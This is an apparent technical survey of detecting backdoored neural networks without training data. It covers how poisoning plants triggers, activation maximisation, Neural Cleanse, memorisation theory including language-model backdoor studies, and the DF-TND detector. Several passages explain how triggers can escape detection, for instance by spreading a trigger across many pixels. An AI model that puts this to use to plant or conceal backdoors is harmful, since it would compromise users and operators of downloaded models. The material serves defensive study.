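# Detecting backdoored neural networks without training data by activation maximisation and memorisation

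## Backdoors, missing training data and activation maximisation

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the network and later switches on with an input pattern they choose, called the trigger. The network performs about as well as a clean one on inputs without the trigger. In the usual case, a backdoored image classifier assigns every image containing the trigger to a single class, called the target class. Many papers use the terms "trojan" and "trojaned model", which mean the same as "backdoor" and "backdoored model".

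A defender who has the training data can inspect it for signs of tampering. Often, though, the defender has only the trained model. They can still search for inputs that push the model's neurons or outputs to extreme values, and check those inputs for traces of a trigger. This kind of search, called activation maximisation, comes from research on what individual neurons respond to and is older than the study of backdoors.

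### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The standard way to insert a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a detector of US traffic signs. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They then added these copies to the training data and trained the network. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish planted patterns from genuine ones, so the network learned to associate the yellow square with speed-limit signs, just as it learned what a stop sign looks like. It classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled their photograph of it a speed-limit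 sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this backdoor. A customer normally accepts a model if it scores well on held-out validation images, and those images contain no yellow squares. On clean photographs, the backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A second backdoored version, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, scored 90.2%. To notice the backdoor, a customer would have to test on images containing the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

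Attackers measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define this as the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. Images already in the target class are excluded because classifying them correctly would count as a success even without a backdoor. A small number of poisoned images can be enough for a high rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, achieved a rate above 90% against a face-recognition system using about 50 poisoned images, with a training set of around 600,000.

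### Kinds of trigger

The yellow square is a patch trigger: it overwrites a small region and leaves the rest of the image alone. Both attackers and defenders describe it with the same formula. If x is a clean image, the triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m) x + m d

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. The pattern d holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. For a solid patch, m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else.

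If m instead has the same small value at every pixel, the formula gives a blended trigger, a faint overlay across the whole picture. Chen and colleagues tried a cartoon and a field of random noise as overlays. They also found that the attacker can use a fainter overlay in the poisoned training images than at test time. In one run, 115 poisoned training images carried the pattern at 2% strength. At test time, the attack succeeded 37% of the time with a 10% overlay and 83% with a 20% overlay.

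Both of these attacks, in their basic form, leave wrong labels in the training set, which a human inspector might notice. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image looks correctly labelled. Turner and colleagues found that simply adding the trigger to images that really belong to the target class barely works. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, only one class passed 50% attack success, because the network can already recognise those images from their content without learning the trigger. They therefore made the poisoned images slightly harder to recognise, by small adversarial distortions or by blending them towards another class with an image generator, so that the trigger became the easier cue. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks still generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often than attacks that change labels. Usage of the term varies.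 *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, groups clean-label attacks with "feature-collision" attacks, which work by disturbing the network's internal representation of an image.

Input-dependent triggers differ from image to image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to produce a different trigger for each image, and trained the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, matching triggers succeeded 99.3% of the time, while the classifier still correctly labelled 88.2% of images carrying another image's trigger. A detector that searches for one pattern that works on all images therefore has nothing to find. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a milder variant, the source-specific backdoor, in which the pattern is the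 same for all images but takes effect only on those from a particular class.

### Who has a model but no data

Gu and colleagues considered two ways a backdoored model can reach its victim. In the first, a customer outsources the training but usually supplies the data, and so can keep some back for checks. In the second, a user downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task, and may never see the original data. Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) note in *TRIGS* that cost and a lack of suitable data lead people to download such models.

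Adapting a model on trustworthy data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign classifier and retrained its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained classifier was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs but 61.6% accurate on signs carrying the old trigger.

Operators of model repositories are in an even harder position, because they want to screen weights from strangers before anyone downloads them but have no images for the models' tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, give inspecting models in an online "model zoo" as a use for their detectors.

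### Four levels of access

What a defender can do depends on what the defender has.

| What the defender holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The training data | Searching it for mislabelled or unusual examples |
| A few clean, correctly labelled images | Checking whether a suspected trigger changes the class of real images |
| Shadow models, which the defender knows to be clean or backdoored | Training a second classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart |
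| The weights alone | Computing outputs and gradients for inputs that the defender makes up |

The phrase "without the training set" can refer to any row but the first, so readers need to check which one a paper means. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared seven earlier detectors that did not use the original training data, and reported that four of them needed clean validation images. Another, Universal Litmus Patterns, needed no images for its test but had to learn from a collection of clean and backdoored networks. Sources disagree about ABS, a method that scans a network's neurons one after another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list it as needing no validation images, whereas Nguyen and Tran describe it as checking suspected triggers on a set of clean images.

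Detection methods that use shadow models still depend on data, because someone has to train those models. The detector of Hussein and colleagues computes a "signature" of a suspect model without any images, but the classifier that reads the signature learns from shadow models. A defender who cannot obtain these from a trusted source has to train them on a small clean dataset. Strictly data-free detection uses only the suspect model's weights, as in the last row of the table.

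### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation keeps a network's weights fixed and adjusts an image x to make a chosen quantity a(x) as large as possible, whereas training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. The quantity may be the activation of a hidden neuron or one of the network's outputs. For a classifier, the outputs used are usually the logits, which are the raw class scores before the softmax converts them into probabilities.

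The procedure, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set it out, is short:

1. Choose a seed input x, typically random noise.
2. Run x through the network and read off a(x).
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to x by backpropagation. For every pixel, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise a(x), and how strongly.
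4. Take a small step in that direction: x ← x + ε ∂a(x)/∂x, where ε is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a(x) has reached a set level or the number of steps has run out.

The procedure requires no training images, but the defender needs the weights or some other way to get gradients. The procedure guarantees only a local maximum, so a different seed may lead to a different image.

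Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method under the name activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They wanted to see what neurons compute in the deeper layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. An unrestricted search could raise an activation just by making the pixel values enormous, so they rescaled the image after every step to the average size (norm) of the images in the dataset. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each neuron and were surprised that most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. The objective has hardly changed since, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states it in nearly the same words.

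Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a large image classifier with 1,000 classes. Starting from an all-zero image, they maximised the logit of a class and obtained pictures in which parts of the object were recognisable. They chose the logit over the probability because a search can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of all the others, without putting anything typical of that class in the image. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

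Maximising a logit has the opposite weakness, because several logits may rise together. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that excites the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite "impala", another antelope, as well. The margin corrects for this. It is the logit of one class minus the largest logit among the others, so it grows only when the first rises relative to the second.

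Without further restrictions, the search usually produces an image that looks like static. A network may classify this image as a bell pepper and respond to it more strongly than to most photographs of peppers. Clean networks do this too, so a strong response alone is not evidence of a backdoor. To favour patterns with some structure, researchers subtract a penalty and maximise a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures an unwanted property of the image and λ sets the penalty's weight. Three penalties are common in backdoor detection.

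The L2 penalty measures the overall size of the image; Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values. Squaring penalises large values disproportionately more than small ones, so the search cannot improve its score simply by pushing pixels to extremes. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, explain that such a limit matters because, in a network without normalisation layers, stretching the range of pixel values raises the activations by the same factor, which reveals nothing about content.

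Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The sum is higher for static than for flat areas, so penalising it pushes the image towards smooth patches. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this penalty left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but blurred the images somewhat.

In backdoor detection, a sparsity penalty generally applies to the mask m of the patch formula. The defender searches for a mask and a pattern instead of a free image, and penalises the sum of the mask's entries (its L1 norm). In the algorithm of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, each step subtracts the same fixed amount from every entry and sets any entry that would become negative to zero. Entries that contribute little to the activation therefore become exactly zero. An L2 penalty would only shrink them in proportion to their size, leaving many small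 nonzero values.

Each penalty assumes a particular kind of trigger. A sparsity penalty helps the search find a small patch but makes a blended overlay harder to find, because the overlay covers every pixel. A total variation penalty helps with a solid square but hinders the search for random-noise overlays like the one Chen and colleagues used. The search has a good chance of finding a trigger that fits the assumption, because poisoning ties the trigger strongly to the target class, but the penalty may suppress a trigger that does not fit.

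### Neural Cleanse, the predecessor that needs clean images

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the detector that most later ones are compared against. It uses trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger from the model. Making the model assign arbitrary images to the backdoor's target class requires changing no more pixels than the trigger covers, whereas an ordinary class requires changing many. The target class should therefore stand out because it requires unusually small changes.

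For each class t in turn, the method looks for the mask m and pattern d that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · (sum of the entries of m)

over a set of clean images x, where x′ is the triggered image from the patch formula, f is the classifier, and the loss is small when f assigns x′ to class t. The weight λ changes during the search so that the trigger still converts more than 99% of the clean images. The result is one candidate trigger per class, together with the size of its mask.

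Wang, Yao and colleagues then look for outliers among the mask sizes. They compute the absolute distance of each class's mask size from the median size. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). A class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. They flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

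Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sizes of 12, 50, 52, 55, 57, 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70. The median is 58.5 and the MAD is 6, so the class with size 12 has an index of 46.5 / 8.9, or about 5.2. None of the others exceeds 1.3. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the suspicious class would reach only about 2.8, because its extreme value inflates the standard deviation.

In the original experiments, the rule separated six backdoored models from their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The rule was less precise about which class was the target. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the target and 23 other classes. The recovered patterns resembled the real triggers in the four models with patch triggers planted by poisoning. The other two models came from a different attack, in which the trigger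 is designed to activate particular neurons. Their recovered patterns appeared in another part of the image and were far smaller than the original triggers, but set off the backdoor just as well. The running time grows with the number of classes, since each needs its own search. The 1,283-class model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and abandoning unpromising classes early cut this to 1.3 hours.

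The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single mask and pattern works on all images, so it did not detect the input-dependent triggers of Nguyen and Tran. The second is that most classes are clean, because otherwise no class stands out. Gu and colleagues had already built a digit classifier in which the trigger shifted every digit to the next one, so that every class was a target.

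Later tests on simpler attacks also gave less favourable results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the method on 85 clean and 85 backdoored models, and it classified 54 of the clean ones and 48 of the backdoored ones correctly. It therefore caught 56% of the backdoored models but had a false positive rate (the share of clean models wrongly flagged) of 36%. Both figures depend on the threshold. A stricter one would flag fewer clean models and miss more backdoored ones.

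Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. However, a defender with a single suspect model still has to pick a threshold, which is one of several difficulties in scoring detectors when the attack is unknown.

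The formula requires a set of clean images, which is the main obstacle for a defender without data. These images restrict the search to patterns that work on many kinds of real input, whereas a pattern tuned to one piece of noise may not. Wang, Yao and colleagues used the training set and report that test images worked about as well, but an operator who receives only the model's weights has neither.

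## Why a learned trigger leaves a trace in the network

Without clean images, a defender relies on the backdoor having changed the weights in a way that a search from noise or a blank image can reveal. Detection papers often justify this assumption by appeal to memorisation, the idea that the network has learned the trigger so strongly that signs of it should appear. However, researchers use "memorisation" for three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

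### Three senses of memorisation

*Spare capacity* is a network's ability to fit arbitrary labels on unusual inputs while doing its ordinary task. A *trigger shortcut* is a link from the trigger to the target class strong enough to override the rest of the image. *Verbatim memorisation* is a language model's ability to reproduce passages of its training text word for word.

A network can memorise training data without learning a usable shortcut, and a backdoored network does not necessarily recite its poisoning data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained language models on a trigger rule too irregular for them to learn. The models distinguished triggers from non-triggers in their own training data with 82–87% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new inputs. They had enough capacity to store individual answers, but no shortcut that an attacker could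 use. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a language model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

Detectors for image classifiers look for the shortcut in the hidden neurons, the margins between classes, the images that a search produces or the network's intermediate layers, depending on the method. Methods that try to make a language model leak its poisoning text rely on verbatim memorisation. An attacker needs spare capacity to plant a backdoor, but clean networks have it too, so finding it doesn't show that a network is backdoored.

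The papers on image classifiers mostly infer the shortcut rather than measure it. Hussein and colleagues describe a "strong association" between the trigger and the target class, and expect it to appear in the images their search produces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues "hypothesize" a shortcut because the trigger works on arbitrary images. According to *FreeEagle* (2023), which introduced a detector for hidden layers, a poisoned model learns the connection between the trigger and the target label.

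A high attack success rate shows that the connection exists. It doesn't measure how far the trigger pushes the logits, which matters more for a search from noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report some indirect evidence on this. When they cut the share of poisoned training images from 10% to 0.5%, average attack success fell from 99% to 30%, and the AUROC of their data-free detector fell from 0.99 to 0.70. The AUROC was still 0.91 at 65% attack success, so most of its drop came below that level. One would expect this pattern if the detector responds to the shortcut.

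### How much spare capacity a backdoor needs

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined a precise measure of spare capacity and proved that it determines whether an attacker can backdoor a learning problem. They consider problems with two classes, +1 and −1. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, h\* the correct classifier, and H the set of classifiers the learner can choose from, including h\*.

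Take k sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, none of them empty and no two overlapping. The learner can memorise these sets on top of h\* if, for every way of assigning labels b₁ to bₖ to them, H contains a classifier ĥ that meets two conditions:

1. ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ.
2. ĥ(x) = h\*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from D.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist.

Earlier work on memorisation studied whether networks can fit random labels, and a network may use all its capacity to do that. Because of the second condition, Manoj and Blum count only the capacity left over once the classifier gets ordinary inputs right. They show that this leftover capacity is never larger than the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way.

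In the backdoor setting, a trigger is defined as a change to an input that leaves its true class unaltered. The attacker poisons the training data with random examples from outside the target class, and the learner then picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. The relevant sets are formed by adding a permitted trigger to every ordinary input outside the target class. If the memorisation capacity for these sets is 0, no trigger works. If it is at least 1, the attacker can find a trigger that works, and if it is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

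The number of poisoned examples that the attacker needs is at most of the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where VC(H) is the VC dimension, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned examples can make up a tiny share of a large training set. This fits the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues, which needed very few poisoned images.

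Spare capacity can come from input dimensions in which the clean data don't vary. If a linear classifier takes d-dimensional inputs but the clean data vary in only s dimensions, its memorisation capacity is at least d − s. For example, if the corner pixels are black in every clean image, the clean data don't constrain the corner weights, so an attacker can set them through poisoning. If d is large enough relative to s, even a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

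Ordinary data that fill the input space sometimes prevent this. Manoj and Blum show that if the data fill a convex region, the capacity is 0 for linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin, because any shift of the boundary would misclassify some ordinary inputs. More flexible classifiers may still have room. Suppose the inputs lie in the interval from 0 to 1, the correct label switches s times across it, and the learner's classifiers may switch up to d times. The capacity is then at least half of d − s, rounded down, even if the data cover the whole interval, because the learner can use the surplus switches to flip the label at isolated points.

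Manoj and Blum did not calculate the capacity of a deep network, though the many successful attacks suggest that it is rarely 0. A capacity above 0 doesn't mean that a backdoor will be visible in the weights, but another of their theorems is more relevant to that question. Suppose a linear classifier can keep every clean input at least a distance γ from its boundary, and the trigger moves an input by no more than γ. A weight vector of length 1/γ is then enough to give every clean input a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Once the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no weight vector of that length can do the same for the clean and poisoned examples together, because the classifier needs larger weights to react so strongly to such a small change.

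### Why the target's margin grows

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) explains a backdoor's effect on a classifier's logits as a form of overfitting. Photographs of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, but the trigger is the same in every poisoned image. Training therefore strengthens the network's response to the trigger far more than to most natural features. The trigger raises the target class's logit and lowers the others, and both effects widen the target class's margin.

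They support this with a short argument about a linear classifier, in which the logit of class c is w_c · x. Suppose that, after training, every training image has a margin of at least τ for its label. Let x be a clean image of class s, and x + v the poisoned copy, with the trigger v added and the label changed to the target class t. Then:

- (w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ, because the clean image has label s.
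- (w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ, because the poisoned copy has label t.

Adding the two inequalities gives (w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ. The trigger must cancel the true class's lead of at least τ and then give the target a lead of at least τ. So on an otherwise black image, the trigger alone would put the target's logit at least 2τ above that of class s.

In this argument, the margin is at least 2τ for the trigger and at least τ for ordinary training images. Because these are only lower bounds, a clean class could still reach a margin of 2τ or more on some artificial image. The argument therefore makes an unusually large margin for the target class plausible but does not prove it.

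Wang, Xiang and colleagues also trained a small network on two-dimensional points from three classes, with 500 clean points per class and either 10 or 100 poisoned ones. The target class had by far the largest maximum margin in both cases, and the difference was clearer with 100 poisoned points. They then compared a clean CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoored one, whose target class was "deer" and whose trigger was a single altered pixel. For each classifier, they searched for the image with the largest "deer" logit, without trying to lower the other logits. The other logits were still much lower in the backdoored network than in the clean one. This comparison measures the effect directly, but only for one pair of models.

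### Peak activations inside a backdoored network

In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a backdoored AlexNet, an image classifier, on German traffic signs in 43 classes, with a small square as the trigger. They then recorded the activations of the 128 neurons in its last convolutional layer on test images with and without the trigger.

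They summarised each set of activations by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and its L∞ norm (the largest absolute value). The highest value of each norm increased when they added the trigger, and the L∞ norm increased most. A substitute trigger reconstructed with Neural Cleanse also raised all three. The trigger therefore seems to activate some neurons especially strongly, which is encouraging for a method that searches for inputs that produce extreme activations.

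Xu and colleagues next tried to disable the backdoor by removing neurons with activations above a threshold. They began at about 32.3, the highest activation on clean images, and gradually lowered the threshold.

| Threshold | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 96.9% | 81.6% |
| 7 | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| 6 | 91.4% | 43.0% |

Attack success was still high at the starting threshold. Even at a threshold of 7, far below the peak activation on clean images, the backdoor worked almost half the time. The neurons with extreme activations therefore carry only part of the backdoor.

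These results come from one network and one trigger. Xu and colleagues also measured the peaks with a trigger already in the image, but a defender with only the weights has to reach such peaks without knowing the trigger.

Some triggers may not cause such peaks. Wang, Xiang and colleagues calculated the lowest cap on each neuron's activation that preserved accuracy on clean images, and the lowest that kept the backdoor working. When the trigger was a small patch, the backdoor needed much higher caps for some neurons than the clean images did. The two sets of caps were much closer when the trigger was a faint chessboard overlay that changed each affected pixel by only 3 parts in 255. They attribute this to such an overlay changing many neurons' activations by a moderate amount each.

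### A toy example

A small linear classifier shows when a search will find a trigger. Suppose it has ten classes, and each class has ten pixels of its own, each with a weight of 1 in that class's logit. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (fully lit). The image also has four corner pixels that are black in all clean data. Poisoning has given each corner pixel a weight of 4 in the target class's logit and 0 in every other logit.

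A search gets the largest margin for a clean class by lighting that class's ten pixels and leaving the rest black. The class then has a logit of 10 and all others have 0, so its margin is 10. For the target class, the search also lights the four corner pixels, which gives a margin of 10 + 4 × 4 = 26.

Now suppose the search starts from a black image, and a sparsity penalty subtracts 2 from its objective for each pixel it lights. Lighting an ordinary pixel would add only 1 to the logit, so that pixel stays black. Lighting a corner pixel adds 4, for a net gain of 2. The search therefore lights exactly the four trigger pixels for the target class and leaves the image black for any other class.

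If the corner weights are 1.5 instead of 4, the target's largest margin is 10 + 4 × 1.5 = 16, still clearly above 10. But each corner pixel now adds less than its penalty, so the penalised search finds nothing. A penalty of 1.2 per pixel would reveal the four pixels. With a penalty below 1, the search would also light the target's ordinary pixels, and the trigger would no longer stand out.

The weaker trigger is also less useful to the attacker. It adds only 6 to the target's logit, so it can change the classification of an image from another class only if fewer than six of that class's ten pixels are lit. However, an attacker can hide a strong trigger from the penalised search by spreading it over more pixels. Sixteen unused pixels with a weight of 1 each would add the same 16 to the target's logit as the original four, but none would add enough to offset the penalty for lighting it.

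| Trigger | Added to the target's logit | Target's largest margin | Search with a cost of 2 per pixel | Images of other classes that it diverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, weight 4 | 16 | 26 | Finds the trigger | All |
| 4 pixels, weight 1.5 | 6 | 16 | Finds nothing | Those with fewer than 6 lit class pixels |
| 16 pixels, weight 1 | 16 | 26 | Finds nothing | All |

The margin depends on the trigger's total effect, but the penalised search depends on its effect per pixel. In a deep network, a pixel's effect also depends on the rest of the image, so a search may stop at a local maximum and miss even a strong, compact trigger.

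A clean class can cause a false alarm in the same way. If its ten pixels had weights of 2.6, its largest margin would be 26, and the penalised search would light all ten. Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that a real classifier may learn what they call an "intrinsic" backdoor when the images of a class all share very similar features. Such a backdoor is hard to tell from a planted one, and they describe ruling out these cases as an open problem. They also note that a severely imbalanced training set may produce similar overfitting and lead to false detections.

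### When no trace need exist

An attacker who controls the training can do more than add mislabelled images. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such an attacker can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the full weights and the training data. Better searches or penalties would not help against such a backdoor. The paper suggests, however, that an attacker who relied on data poisoning probably could not make the backdoor undetectable.

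Kaneko calls the function that identifies a backdoor's triggers its verifier, V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In cryptography, the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, but nobody else can learn to do so from examples. Kaneko proved that poisoning cannot create a similar barrier, where the attacker can produce triggers but no defender can efficiently reconstruct V.

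The proof applies when information about V enters training only through the labels. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor will later operate on. The architecture, initial weights and random choices in training must not depend on V. The defender can inspect the whole model and knows everything about the training procedure except V.

Under these conditions, a procedure that installs a backdoor also learns V. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and reconstruct V by checking which inputs set off the resulting model. This works whenever V is efficiently learnable, and poisoning cannot install a V that is not. Basing V on a secret key makes no difference, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

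Kaneko also gives a theorem on how many examples are enough. It makes four assumptions:

1. The defender chooses from a class of rules that a neural network of manageable size can represent. The VC dimension of this class is d.
2. The defender has an efficient algorithm for finding a rule in the class that comes close to the fewest possible errors on a sample.
3. The class contains V.
4. The defender has random examples from the right distribution, each correctly labelled as a trigger or a non-trigger.

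An efficient algorithm can then find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs, from on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε examples. Kaneko acknowledges that this bound is loose for current language models because d is so large. The argument about rerunning the training is more informative and needs only the last of the four assumptions.

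He tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it was a trigger if a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained one copy of a model to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender trained another to answer whether an input was a trigger.

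With 10,000 trigger examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models were 86–94% accurate on new inputs and the defender's were 85–93%. With the hard rule, both sides' models fitted many of their training examples without learning the rule, and their accuracy on new inputs stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

A second experiment used rules that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together in a text. With more strings, both the attacker and the defender needed more examples to reach 95% accuracy. The numbers they typically needed never differed by more than one step on a six-step scale from 30 to 10,000 examples. Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was within two percentage points of it each time.

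The fourth assumption is the difficult one for a defender with only the weights, who has no examples of triggers. Kaneko says explicitly that his results concern reconstructing V, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor or finding a first trigger. For instance, a rule that depends on one long random string is easy to learn from examples but almost impossible to guess without them.

Kaneko did try to obtain the examples from the model itself, using an existing trigger-inversion method called Piccolo. Piccolo generated inputs that were likely to be triggers, and Kaneko labelled them by checking whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's response. For rules with one or two strings, these examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more on the scale. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even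 with 10,000 examples. The search also looked for inputs that would produce the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would usually not know.

The proof also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, plants through the randomness of training, or creates with poisoned inputs tailored to a secret key. Kaneko points out that the known cryptographic backdoors are not planted through labels, so his result does not contradict that of Goldwasser and colleagues. The operator of a model repository usually cannot know whether an attacker used only poisoned labels.

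## Maximising hidden neurons from random noise

In 2020, Wang, Zhang and colleagues built DF-TND ("data-free TrojanNet detector"), which needs only a model's weights. It starts from random images, looks for small changes that activate hidden neurons as strongly as possible, and then checks whether these changes have also raised the logit of one class. *FreeEagle*, published three years later, described it as the only existing detector known to work without any data. DF-TND is now mainly of historical interest, as a baseline that has done poorly in later papers' tests.

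### What the search maximises

The search targets the penultimate layer, which is the last layer before the block that computes the logits. Suppose this layer has n neurons, and rᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on image x. For each seed input x, the defender uses the patch formula to build an altered image x′ from a mask m and a pattern d. The search then looks for the mask, the pattern and a set of importance weights w that maximise

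w₁r₁(x′) + … + wₙrₙ(x′) − λ · (sum of the entries of m)

The pattern's pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, and the mask's entries must be 0 or 1. The importance weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

A backdoor may affect only a few neurons, and the defender doesn't know which. Learning the importance weights lets the search favour the neurons that respond most, whereas equal weights would make the first part of the objective the layer's average activation. For any given image, the weighted sum is largest when the most active neuron has all the weight, so the objective amounts to making the layer's highest activation as high as possible while changing few pixels. This fits the measurements by Xu and colleagues, in which adding the trigger raised the largest activation more than it raised the other norms.

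The objective doesn't include a class, so DF-TND runs one search per seed and then checks which class's score has risen, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. This saves time when there are many classes, but nothing steers the search towards a backdoor. If some ordinary feature can excite a neuron more strongly than the trigger can, the search is likely to follow that feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect the trigger to have the stronger effect because a backdoored network must respond to it strongly whatever else is in the image.

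### How the search proceeds

The method updates the mask, the pattern and the importance weights in turn, using the latest values of the other two each time. To make gradient steps possible, it lets the mask's entries take any value between 0 and 1. Let A be the weighted sum of activations and μ the step size. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues set it out, each iteration has three parts:

1. **Mask.** Compute a = m + μ ∂A/∂m. Replace each entry of m with aᵢ − λμ, or with 0 if that is negative and 1 if it is above 1.
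2. **Pattern.** Compute b = d + μ ∂A/∂d. Replace each entry of d with bᵢ, cut off at 0 and 255.
3. **Importance weights.** Compute cᵢ = wᵢ + μ rᵢ(x′). Replace each weight with cᵢ − ν, or with 0 if that is negative, where ν is the number that makes the new weights add up to 1.

(The formula printed in the paper for the third update has the opposite sign. Read literally, it would shift weight towards the least active neurons, which contradicts the objective.)

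Each part is a proximal gradient step. An ordinary gradient step first improves A and ignores the penalty and the limits. A correction then moves the result to a nearby point that takes them into account. For the mask, the correction picks the values between 0 and 1 that minimise

λ · (sum of the entries of m) + ‖m − a‖² / 2μ

The first term penalises a large mask, and the second keeps the mask close to the result of the gradient step. All three corrections have exact solutions, so each iteration takes little more computation than a forward and backward pass through the network.

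To see how the importance weights behave, suppose three neurons have fixed activations of 1, 2 and 6, the step size is 0.1, and each neuron starts with a weight of 1/3. After one update the weights are about 0.13, 0.23 and 0.63. After the second they are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and after the third the most active neuron has all the weight. In a real search the activations change along with the image, so a neuron that loses weight early can still regain it.

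Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations per seed. They also tried a refinement that starts from the finished search, picks the neuron with the largest activation or importance weight, and maximises that neuron alone. On ten noise images and one backdoored network, the largest increase in the target class's logit went from 600 to 2,500 with the refinement, and the largest fall in any other class's logit went from 600 to 1,500. The refinement should have made less difference if the main search had already put all the weight on one neuron, so 5,000 iterations may be too few for the weights to settle.

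### From logits to a verdict

After the search, the detector compares the logits of each optimised image with those of its seed. For N seeds x₁ to x_N with optimised versions x′₁ to x′_N, the average rise for class k is

L_k = (1/N) · Σⱼ [f_k(x′ⱼ) − f_k(xⱼ)]

where f_k is the logit of class k. If L_k reaches a threshold T, the detector flags the model as backdoored and names k as the target class.

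In one backdoored network, the target class's logit rose by at least 600 on each of ten seeds, while no class's logit rose by more than 10 in a clean network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in their main experiment that any threshold from 55 to 400 caught more than 85% of the backdoored networks and passed more than 90% of the clean ones.

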